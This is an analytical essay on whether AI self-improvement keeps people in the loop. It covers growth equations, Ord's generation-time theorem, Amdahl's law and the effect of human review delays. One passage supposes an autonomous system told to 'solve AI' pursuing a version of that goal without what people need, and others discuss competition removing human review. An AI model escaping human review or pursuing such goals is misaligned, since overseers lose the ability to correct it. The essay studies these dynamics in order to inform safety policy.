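The most detailed case that people will stay useful is *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models. Lambert accepts that models have become central to building models, but he expects each round of improvement to lose something to friction, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

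AI is best at improving a single number. An agent can run experiments on its own to lower a model's loss, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people. In post-training, Lambert attributes over 90% of the difficulty to the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without harming the model's other abilities. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and he thinks this skill is too broad for models to master as they mastered narrower ones. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks, but it never changed his job.

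Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher can get a great deal out of three or four. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas. Lambert concludes that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take. He adds that people will always decide who gets the chips, though he considers this a minor source of friction.

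A reader commenting on Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent or just today's bottleneck. Lambert's examples mostly describe today's bottleneck. AutoML searched among options that researchers had specified in advance, whereas an agent can write a method nobody listed, so AutoML's failure is weak evidence that agents will fail. Human managers can't think of enough good tasks, but the shortage would ease if models learned to think of them. Lambert says models will soon face the same problem, which is plausible for copies that all think alike, but he doesn't show that they must.

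The intuition he has in mind is usually called research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. AI may acquire this skill as it has others. People develop taste by watching many ideas succeed and fail, and a company could train a model on its own records of experiments. But it has far fewer of these records than coding problems, and finding out whether an idea works at full scale can take an entire frontier training run. This is a good reason to expect AI to acquire taste late, but not to conclude that it never can.

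Mathematics gives some support to both sides. Lambert doubted that models would soon make discoveries that open up new approaches. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI produced in 2026, including a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Models can evidently do more than refine other people's ideas. But a proof is right or wrong, and software can often check it, while a new approach to training AI may look like a failure for years before it works.

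### Choosing to keep people involved

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), from Meta's FAIR research laboratory, propose that people stay in the loop, without predicting that they will. They want developers to replace the goal of self-improving AI with "co-improvement", in which people and AI do AI research together and each gets better at it. Models became good at coding after companies built tests and training data for it. Weston and Foerster would do the same for research collaboration, from identifying problems to analyzing errors, and judge the results by the quality of the research rather than the number of papers.

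They think this would be faster because AI isn't yet good enough to improve itself unaided, and because people and AI currently have different strengths. They also point out that major advances often needed both new data and a new method. AlexNet, a neural network, learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Later, researchers used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and produced models that reason step by step. Each advance took people a lot of effort and many dead ends, so anything that makes them better at searching should bring the next one sooner.

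This is a reasonable argument for teams over unaided AI today, although Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, so the argument is temporary. It stops holding once AI alone does better research than the team, because co-improvement is then the slower route.

Their argument about safety is stronger. People who take part in every step can see where the research is going and change its direction. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need. To prevent this, people have to know what they want and understand the research well enough to notice when it is going wrong, though they don't have to be the better researchers. Understanding the research that well gets harder as the work speeds up.

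Weston and Foerster concede that success would produce a superintelligence able to improve itself, but they also say that people should always remain a necessary part of decisions. These statements are compatible only if "necessary" means that society insists on human consent, since by then the AI could act without it. Their training program might help AI reach that point sooner. A model that learns to identify good research problems with people is acquiring research taste, the skill that Lambert expects to keep people in the loop.

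Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. Jakob Foerster and Jeff Clune co-wrote *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system meant to automate research from start to finish, but they now disagree. Weston and Foerster contrast their co-improvement proposal with that approach. Clune argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should work on it and use the process itself to make AI safer.

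Clune could be right that a full loop is inevitable even if most developers preferred co-improvement, because one determined group would be enough to build it. But it may not come soon, and a longer partial stage would give Clune and everyone else more time for the safety work.

### Whether competition removes the human steps

A company may drop people from the loop while they are still useful, just because they are slow. Genewein and colleagues expect that as AI makes more intellectual work cheap, the tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole, so companies have an incentive to automate the part that people still do.

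Suppose a project takes nine days of research and one day of human review. A rival that skips the review finishes in nine days instead of ten, which is hardly worth the risk. If AI then cuts the research to one day, the rival finishes in one day instead of two. The review takes no longer than before, but keeping it now doubles the project's total time.

Competition puts less pressure on companies to remove people from decisions that come up rarely. A company may run thousands of experiments for every frontier model it releases, so an hour's delay on each experiment would be crippling, while a week's thought before a release would slow it only slightly and might prevent a disaster. Drexler argues that competition gives companies little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI. That seems right if only speed matters. But if AI's strategic advice became clearly better than the executives'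 own judgment, a company that ignored it would fall behind, and executives who always followed it would no longer really be making the decisions.

Delays in the wider economy do less to keep people in the loop than they seem to. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even with much better robots, transforming the whole economy would still happen on a human timescale, but it distinguishes this from the narrower question of models improving models. A company could remove people from its software improvement loop while its customers were still deciding whether to buy an earlier product.

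None of these writers identifies a research skill that people are bound to keep. A stable partial loop would therefore depend on people choosing to keep their authority, which competition makes harder for one company than for all of them together. A laboratory that kept the one-day review on its own would fall further behind its rivals each time its models got faster, but it would lose no ground to them by doing the review if the law required it of everyone.

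## Mathematical models of a loop without people

If nobody reviews anything, the loop becomes simple enough to describe in one equation. Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and a single number *A* stands for how good the AI is. A better AI makes improvements faster, so the speed at which *A* grows depends on *A* itself:

dA/dt = kA^q

The left side is the speed of improvement. On the right, *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent *q* determines how much a better AI speeds things up. When *q* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed. *A* then has twice as far to go to double again but moves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When *q* is above 1 the doublings get shorter, and when it is below 1 they get longer. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − q) times as long as the one before. If the first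 takes 12 months, the rest go like this:

| *q* | First five doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 40 months |

At *q* = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. *A* has no ceiling, but ten doublings take a human lifetime. (The invented all-AI laboratory whose doublings took twelve, fifteen and nearly nineteen months had a *q* of about 0.68.)

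At *q* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. Ten of them multiply *A* by 1,024 in about 40 months, and all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into little more than another month:

12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … = 12/(1 − 0.71) ≈ 41 months

*A* therefore passes every finite level before a fixed date, which is the definition of singular growth. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if *k* is 1 and *A* starts at A₀, the time until that date is 1/((q − 1)A₀^(q − 1)). This time is finite for any *q* above 1, but it can be long. At *q* = 1.01, with the same twelve-month first doubling, it is about 145 years.

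### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent work derives *q* from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

*L* is the amount of research labor and δ is how productive it is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but makes it only 1.41 times as fast at λ = 0.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

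The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the amount of labor stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 1 the growth rate halves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data taken from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

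With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth slows down. In Jones's original model, a growing population keeps it going by supplying more researchers. In a full loop, better software does this instead. If *A* measures how much research each chip can do, then total AI labor is the stock of compute, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

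Since *C* is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, so this is the equation at the start of the section, with *q* = 1 + λ − β.

So *q* exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort. To keep the growth rate steady while *A* doubles, the company needs 2^(1/r) times as much labor, and the doubling supplies twice as much. If *r* is 2, it needs 1.41 times as much and gets 2, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much and still gets only 2, so progress slows. (Published estimates for AI and other software fall on both sides of 1.)

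Two loops with the same *r* can run at very different speeds. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, *r* is 2 and *q* is 1.3. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, *r* is still 2 but *q* is 1.1. If the first doubling takes a year in both loops, *A* becomes infinite after about five years in the first and about fifteen in the second. A forecaster who knows only *r* can therefore tell whether progress accelerates, but not how soon it becomes very fast.

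Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averaged from estimates for three areas of AI research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. If the series continued, it would reach infinity within another two months, so it can't be extrapolated that far.

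A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, the opposite of the effect of duplicated effort. Jones's model doesn't allow this, though it might be true of machines. If λ is capped at 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up still happens, but it takes about 23 months instead of 17.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out a loop of this kind long before the economists did. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling after that takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

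2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

This is the growth equation with *q* = 2. It assumes no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and ideas that never get harder to find (β = 0).

The original model is slower, and its speed depends on how much is spent on machines each year. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two once artificial talent in computer science equaled human talent. If yearly spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the machines soon get so cheap that the budget hardly matters.

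Solomonoff did not believe the infinity in his equations, because he thought such results usually mean the equations are breaking down. He instead expected the scientific community to become a hundred times larger within 11 years. He compared the effect to presenting people with relativity, airplanes, lasers, nuclear power and computers in a single year.

The weakest assumption is β = 0, because the productivity of chip research has fallen, as Thorstad points out against Bostrom. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suggested an effect in the other direction. The parts of one large machine can exchange information in full detail, whereas two scientists have to talk, so the machine's output should grow by a much larger factor than its capacity, which would put λ above 1.

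### Ord's correction

With the equation dA/dt = kA^q, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation.

He begins by letting the speed of improvement be any function of *A*, written f(A), instead of a power. The time *A* needs to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed. Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). If the total is finite, growth is singular. For powers above 1 it always is, but for

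dA/dt = A log A

the total is infinite, even though growth is much faster than exponential. Under this equation *A* squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. It never runs out of time to do it again.

This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and, because they share their findings, each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same suggestion in 2003, for much the same reason. A little duplicated effort among the researchers would prevent this result.

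It also shows how hard it would be to recognize singular growth while it is happening. If the A log A equation starts at *A* = 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take 7, 5, 3.9 and 3.2 months. This growth stays ahead of the series for *q* = 1.5 through the eighth doubling, yet *q* = 1.5 reaches infinity in month 41 and A log A never does. A company that measured its progress through eight doublings, a 256-fold improvement, would probably guess wrong about which curve it was on.

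Ord's more important point is that improvement comes in steps. A company trains a model, puts it to work, and uses the results to train the next. Let Aₙ be the ability of the AI after *n* trips around the loop. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose each trip around the loop takes a year and adds f(A) = A² to *A*, which starts at 2. The yearly values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is explosive, but every value is finite and only finitely many steps come before any given date, so *A* can't reach infinity by any finite date. The smooth equation dA/dt = A², also starting at 2, reaches infinity after six months, before the stepwise model has finished its first trip.

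Real generations can take different amounts of time, so Ord gives each its own generation time, Tₙ. If the generations take 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ years and keep halving, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ years and so on, the total grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date. For infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, the generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, because even times that approach zero can have an infinite sum.

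This leads to his theorem. Growth is singular exactly when

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in *A* add up to an infinite one.

Singular growth requires both conditions. If there is any minimum generation time, however short, the times add up to infinity and singular growth is impossible. *A* can still grow faster than exponentially if each generation multiplies it by more than the last did. On this account, we should expect a strong loop to produce growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, which never occurs in the smooth equation.

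The theorem classifies curves by how they end, which can be a poor guide to whether their early growth would look like an explosion to people living through it. For example, a loop whose *n*th generation lasts 1/n years and multiplies *A* by 2^A isn't singular, but starting from *A* = 1 it passes any number with a practical meaning in about two years. If each generation instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to *A*, the loop is singular, but *A* takes about a century to become infinite and gains less than 70 in the first fifty years.

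### What a minimum generation time does

If each generation in the series for *q* = 1.5 doubles *A* but none can take less than a month, the first eight still take about 38 months in all. The ninth would take three weeks without the limit, but now takes a month, as does every generation after it. *A* therefore no longer becomes infinite in month 41. It doubles every month instead, or 4,096-fold a year, for as long as the process lasts.

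The minimum cycle length does not affect the first three years, but it completely changes the model's long-run behavior. It matters most when it is long compared with the time the early doublings take. With a six-month minimum, this loop would stop accelerating after its third generation and settle at a fourfold gain per year. The minimum cycle length may therefore matter more than the exact value of *q* to how people would experience an intelligence explosion.

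Ord expects some minimum loop time because the quick loops don't improve much on their own. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Chan and colleagues say the longest current training runs last three months or more. They add that companies might avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training, though how far this can go is unclear. If a company kept human review, that would also set a minimum loop time.

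Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply *A* by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks, then to about three weeks. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but growth isn't singular because each generation still takes six months. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one shorter.

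*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) supports Ord on this with a separate model, a smooth equation with a delay between an advance and the extra research it makes possible. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small advances grow from cycle to cycle. But however much research the company does, the growth rate of their effect can't exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month delay, the effect of an advance can double at most once every six months. To go faster, the company has to shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback.

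### How many researchers can work at once

Another weakness of Jones's equation is that it puts no limit on the speed of progress when *L* becomes enormous. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make it a hundred times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding workers can speed up progress only so much. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. The same is true of AI research, since some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work and learn from each other's results.

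Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a company can use at once. Better tools, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents, raise the limit, but improving the tools is itself a research problem. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions stand. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology advances, the explosion happens later and more gradually. If it grows only at an ordinary exponential rate, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

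Copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines replace people. But he has no estimate of how fast the limit rises afterward, and hardly anyone has studied the question. Past data on *r* can't be used to estimate it, because human research teams never grew fast enough to run into the problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research task for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

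### What *A* leaves out

The step from *L* to *CA* works only if *A* is the amount of research a chip can do, which depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run. Most estimates of *r* for AI instead use the compute needed to *train* a model. Chan and colleagues show that using training efficiency gives the same equation if a more capable model counts as proportionally more researchers, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

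In either case, the equation describes an increase in labor. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and says that nobody using the equation has yet modeled an intelligence explosion. He regards the modeled increase as a lower bound, because AI that is as good at research as people could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

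Tadepalli objects to treating quantity and quality as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and models the range of research tasks AI can do separately from how cheaply it does them. His objection weakens Ord's lower bound only if AI can't yet do all the research. In that case, a company could have a billion copies that all get stuck on the same tasks. Once AI can do all the research, cheaper copies provide extra help on every task.

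The choice of scale is also a problem, as it was for Chalmers, because growth can be faster than exponential in *A* but not in its logarithm. Growth that is singular in *A* is also singular in its logarithm, since if *A* goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

But some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord points out that a model that never failed at the kinds of task METR tests would have an infinite time horizon. It could still lack creativity, or learn from new experience much more slowly than a person does.

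### Where the equations stop working

None of these writers expects an infinite *A*. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have checked Jones's equation against growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. The exponents may also change. *r* must eventually fall below 1 as algorithms approach physical and computational limits, and nobody knows how much improvement is available before then. In Burtsev's model, an accelerating loop fades once the difficulty of research grows faster than the strength of the feedback, unless a new kind of AI creates more room for improvement.

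Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards the minimum machines can achieve, and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches that minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate than before. Finally, *A* levels off, perhaps because the chips or the training data limit it, and perhaps long before AI gets close to the most intelligent a machine could be.

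That sequence assumes each generation improves *A* by the same percentage, which is a guess. But Ord notes that a loop could be dangerous without accelerating indefinitely, if automation made AI research ten times faster and the pace then held steady.

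## Mathematical models of a loop with people in it

A better AI speeds up only the work that AI does, which in a full loop is all of it. When people keep part of the work, the gain depends on how much is left for them to do.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which AI can do 90 and only people can do ten. If AI works ten times faster than people, its part takes nine days and the project takes 19, so the whole runs 5.3 times faster. If AI's part takes no time at all, the project still takes ten days, and the speed-up is tenfold. In general, if people's work makes up a share *h* of the original time and AI does the rest *s* times faster,

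speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

In the 19-day project, people's ten days are already more than half of the total. Making AI ten times faster again brings the project down to 10.9 days, and after that no further increase in AI's speed can save even one more day. Halving the human part at that point would cut the project to about six days. Once AI is fast, a shrinking human share therefore matters much more than a faster AI. (The top row and the left-hand column are equally flat, so handing more work to an AI that is only ten times faster than people runs into a limit of its own.)

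The share in this formula is a share of time. If writing code takes a fifth of a research team's time, an AI that writes all of it instantly makes the team only 1.25 times faster.

The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the argument to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research very quickly. In the discussion under it, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one comment sums up the objection: "a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link". The scenario's defenders have a fair reply, also given there, that its milestones require AI to beat people at every task of a given kind, including the one hardest for AI. A "superhuman coder", for example, has to outdo all research engineers at all of their engineering work. On that reading, no slow human step remains within engineering once AI reaches the milestone. But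 the hardest task then determines when AI gets there, so Amdahl's law is a reason to expect the milestone later.

### When one task can make up for another

Amdahl's law assumes that extra work on one task never makes up for too little work on another. In research, it often can. A team that picks its experiments badly can partly compensate by running many more, and a team that runs experiments slowly can compensate by picking them well.

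Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0 the tasks can't replace each other at all, and a higher σ means they can do so more easily. Tadepalli works out how much research a fixed human staff could produce with unlimited AI labor on every task AI can do. If *h* is now the share of tasks that only people can do, research output can rise by at most a factor of

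1/h^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's limit, so a human share of 10% limits the gain to tenfold. At σ = 0.5 the limit for the same share rises to a hundredfold.

The extra factor of ten comes from the way effort on different tasks combines. When AI takes over 90% of the tasks, the whole staff moves to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human effort. At σ = 0, output depends on whichever task gets the least effort, so it rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the effort on all tasks, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. AI's tasks add nothing to that average, because the reciprocal of an unlimited amount of effort is zero. The human tasks each have a reciprocal of 1/10 and make up a tenth of the total, so the average is 1/100 and output is 100 times higher.

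A company gets near that ceiling only with enormous amounts of AI labor. In the same model, the equivalent of 100 AI researchers per human researcher gives a 55-fold gain.

Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, borrowed from an Epoch AI model of automation, and allows for values from 0 to 0.83. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 when σ is 0, about 370 when it is 0.61 and about 760,000 when it is 0.83. So a company whose AI can do 90% of the research could be about to reach its ceiling, or so far below it that the human tasks will hardly ever slow it down.

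### Human approval as a fixed delay

People may also hold up a loop in which AI does all the research, if each new model needs their approval. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The technical work on the first generation takes six months, and each generation halves the time the next one needs. Without any review, the times add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

and infinitely many generations fit into a year. Now suppose that people spend one month reviewing each model before it can start work on its successor.

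| Generation | Technical work | Finished without review (month) | Finished with review (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 months | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 3 weeks | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 11 days | 11.6 | 16.6 |
| 12 | 2 hours | just under 12 | just under 24 |

The review delays the first generation by one month, which makes little difference. By the twelfth generation, review takes up almost all of the time. However fast the AI becomes, there are never more than 12 generations in a year. By Ord's theorem, a minimum generation time rules out singular growth.

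With twelve generations a year, the speed of progress still depends on how much each generation improves the AI. If each makes it 10% better, the AI becomes about three times better in a year, while monthly doublings would make it 4,096 times better. Reviewing every generation also gives the company a reason to make larger improvements in each one, and if the gains keep getting larger, growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks several restrictions might be warranted, including a limit on how much capability may increase per month. That would remove the advantage of larger steps, if people could measure capability well enough to enforce it.

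A review slows the loop only if it comes before the model's first use inside the company. A company might instead hold back only the public release and let a new model start building its successor while people are still reviewing it. The month of review would then not slow the loop, but an unapproved model would be doing the research. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluation before internal use begins.

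A month is also a guess. Reviews could get shorter if AI helped with them, or longer if each model were harder to understand than the last. A pause in development has the same effect as one very long review. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether human review was a large part of the cycle.

### How strong is the loop now?

In today's laboratories, people and AI work on the same problems together, and the mix keeps changing. There is no fixed list of human tasks and no fixed month of review. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how strongly each part of the loop responds to the part before it, without trying to describe the division of labor.

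They measure each response as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% faster progress, the elasticity is 0.5. The strength of a loop with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it. The growth exponent *q* is also an elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when *A* rises by 1%. In Jones's equation *q* is constant, but Cunningham and colleagues let it change as the work changes.

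Their loop has three steps. More research improves the algorithms, better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model adds to the research. With the number of people and chips held fixed, progress keeps speeding up if

(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The first factor is *r*, the returns to research effort. In the full loop described earlier, doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the amount of research, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and only *r* matters. In a partial loop, those two factors usually multiply to less than 1, because a better model doesn't give the company more people and may not help them choose what to work on.

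Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the quantities in the condition. They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The rate at which scores rise with training compute suggests that doubling algorithmic efficiency should add about 4.5 points.

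For the next doubling to come as quickly as the last, those 4.5 points have to double the company's research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make the company's research roughly 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

No experiment has measured this figure, so the estimate relies on engineers' own reports. When Anthropic launched its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

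At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under 50%, short of the 100% needed. The three factors multiply to about 0.56, so the loop would not keep accelerating without more people or chips. If a company kept adding them and the factors stayed constant, total progress would still be 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as large as without the loop. This is the same formula as for a mediocre self-improver working alongside people.

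### How easily the answer changes

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the help they got. Research also needs experimental compute, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research. And the survey appeared with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points came from a different model.

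But an average over 16 points can understate the most recent gains. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the first 12 would have added about 6% and each of the last four about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

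The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop is already self-sustaining. With the lowest figure, which covers only pretraining at small scale, the threshold is above 40%. Research effort may also have recently grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

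A company's research budget offers a way to check the 9% without asking engineers. If the company divides that budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much its research would gain from having more of them. Older data suggest that improving a model by one ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15–30% more AI researchers. If AI labor took up a fifth of the budget, each point would add only 3–6% to research. To reach 15% per point, the share would have to be at least half. Outsiders don't know the real share, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish it.

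This check makes it more likely that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, but neither calculation shows by how much. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains from automation are below the threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it, but they cite the same calibration, so their statement is not independent evidence.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than with others, so progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a training process of two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve.

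Suppose each algorithm accounts for half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that algorithm ten times more efficient, total computation falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if AI reduced that algorithm's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. This is Amdahl's law again, with computation in place of time. At first the loop can look self-sustaining, because improving the one algorithm makes the whole system more efficient, which helps AI improve that algorithm further. The rapid improvement ends when most of the remaining computation is in the algorithm AI can't improve.

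A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to perfect. If the low-level code that runs on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

The biggest spurts should come where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as when engineers try to reduce the cost of running a finished model. A new network design is harder to judge because its benefits may appear only at large scale. A company that measured its progress during a spurt could easily conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun. But a spurt might also last long enough for AI to learn to improve the next bottleneck, and several spurts in a row would look much like steady acceleration.

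### Narrow and broad ability

The loop depends on the abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call *narrow* capability. They call the abilities that matter for the wider economy *broad* capability. The condition does not require AI to get better at anything besides improving algorithms, so narrow capability could accelerate on its own.

For example, suppose successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, so the loop is accelerating. The first doubling improves the AI's broad capability by 8%, the second by 4% and the third by 2%, perhaps because the training data contain little about the work in question. Broad capability then grows by about 0.7% a month during the first doubling, 0.5% during the second and 0.3% during the third. The laboratory's own measurements show an explosion, while its customers see progress slowing down. (These numbers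 are invented too.)

For broad capability to accelerate too, the gain from each doubling of efficiency must not shrink faster than the doublings speed up. Benchmark scores have risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute, which suggests that the gains aren't shrinking. But most benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, so they are a poor test of whether harder-to-judge abilities keep up.

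Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more plausible in the near term than a broad one. They would expect it mostly in software, games, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the result. People would still do the work that depends on judgment, including parts of AI research, and that work could become the bottleneck. The acceleration might not stay narrow, because an AI that was good only at optimizing algorithms might find one that learns from very few examples, and such an algorithm would help with almost everything.

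### Whether automation can outrun the human share

All these limits weaken if AI keeps taking over the tasks that cause them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research and the wider economy together. They conclude that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

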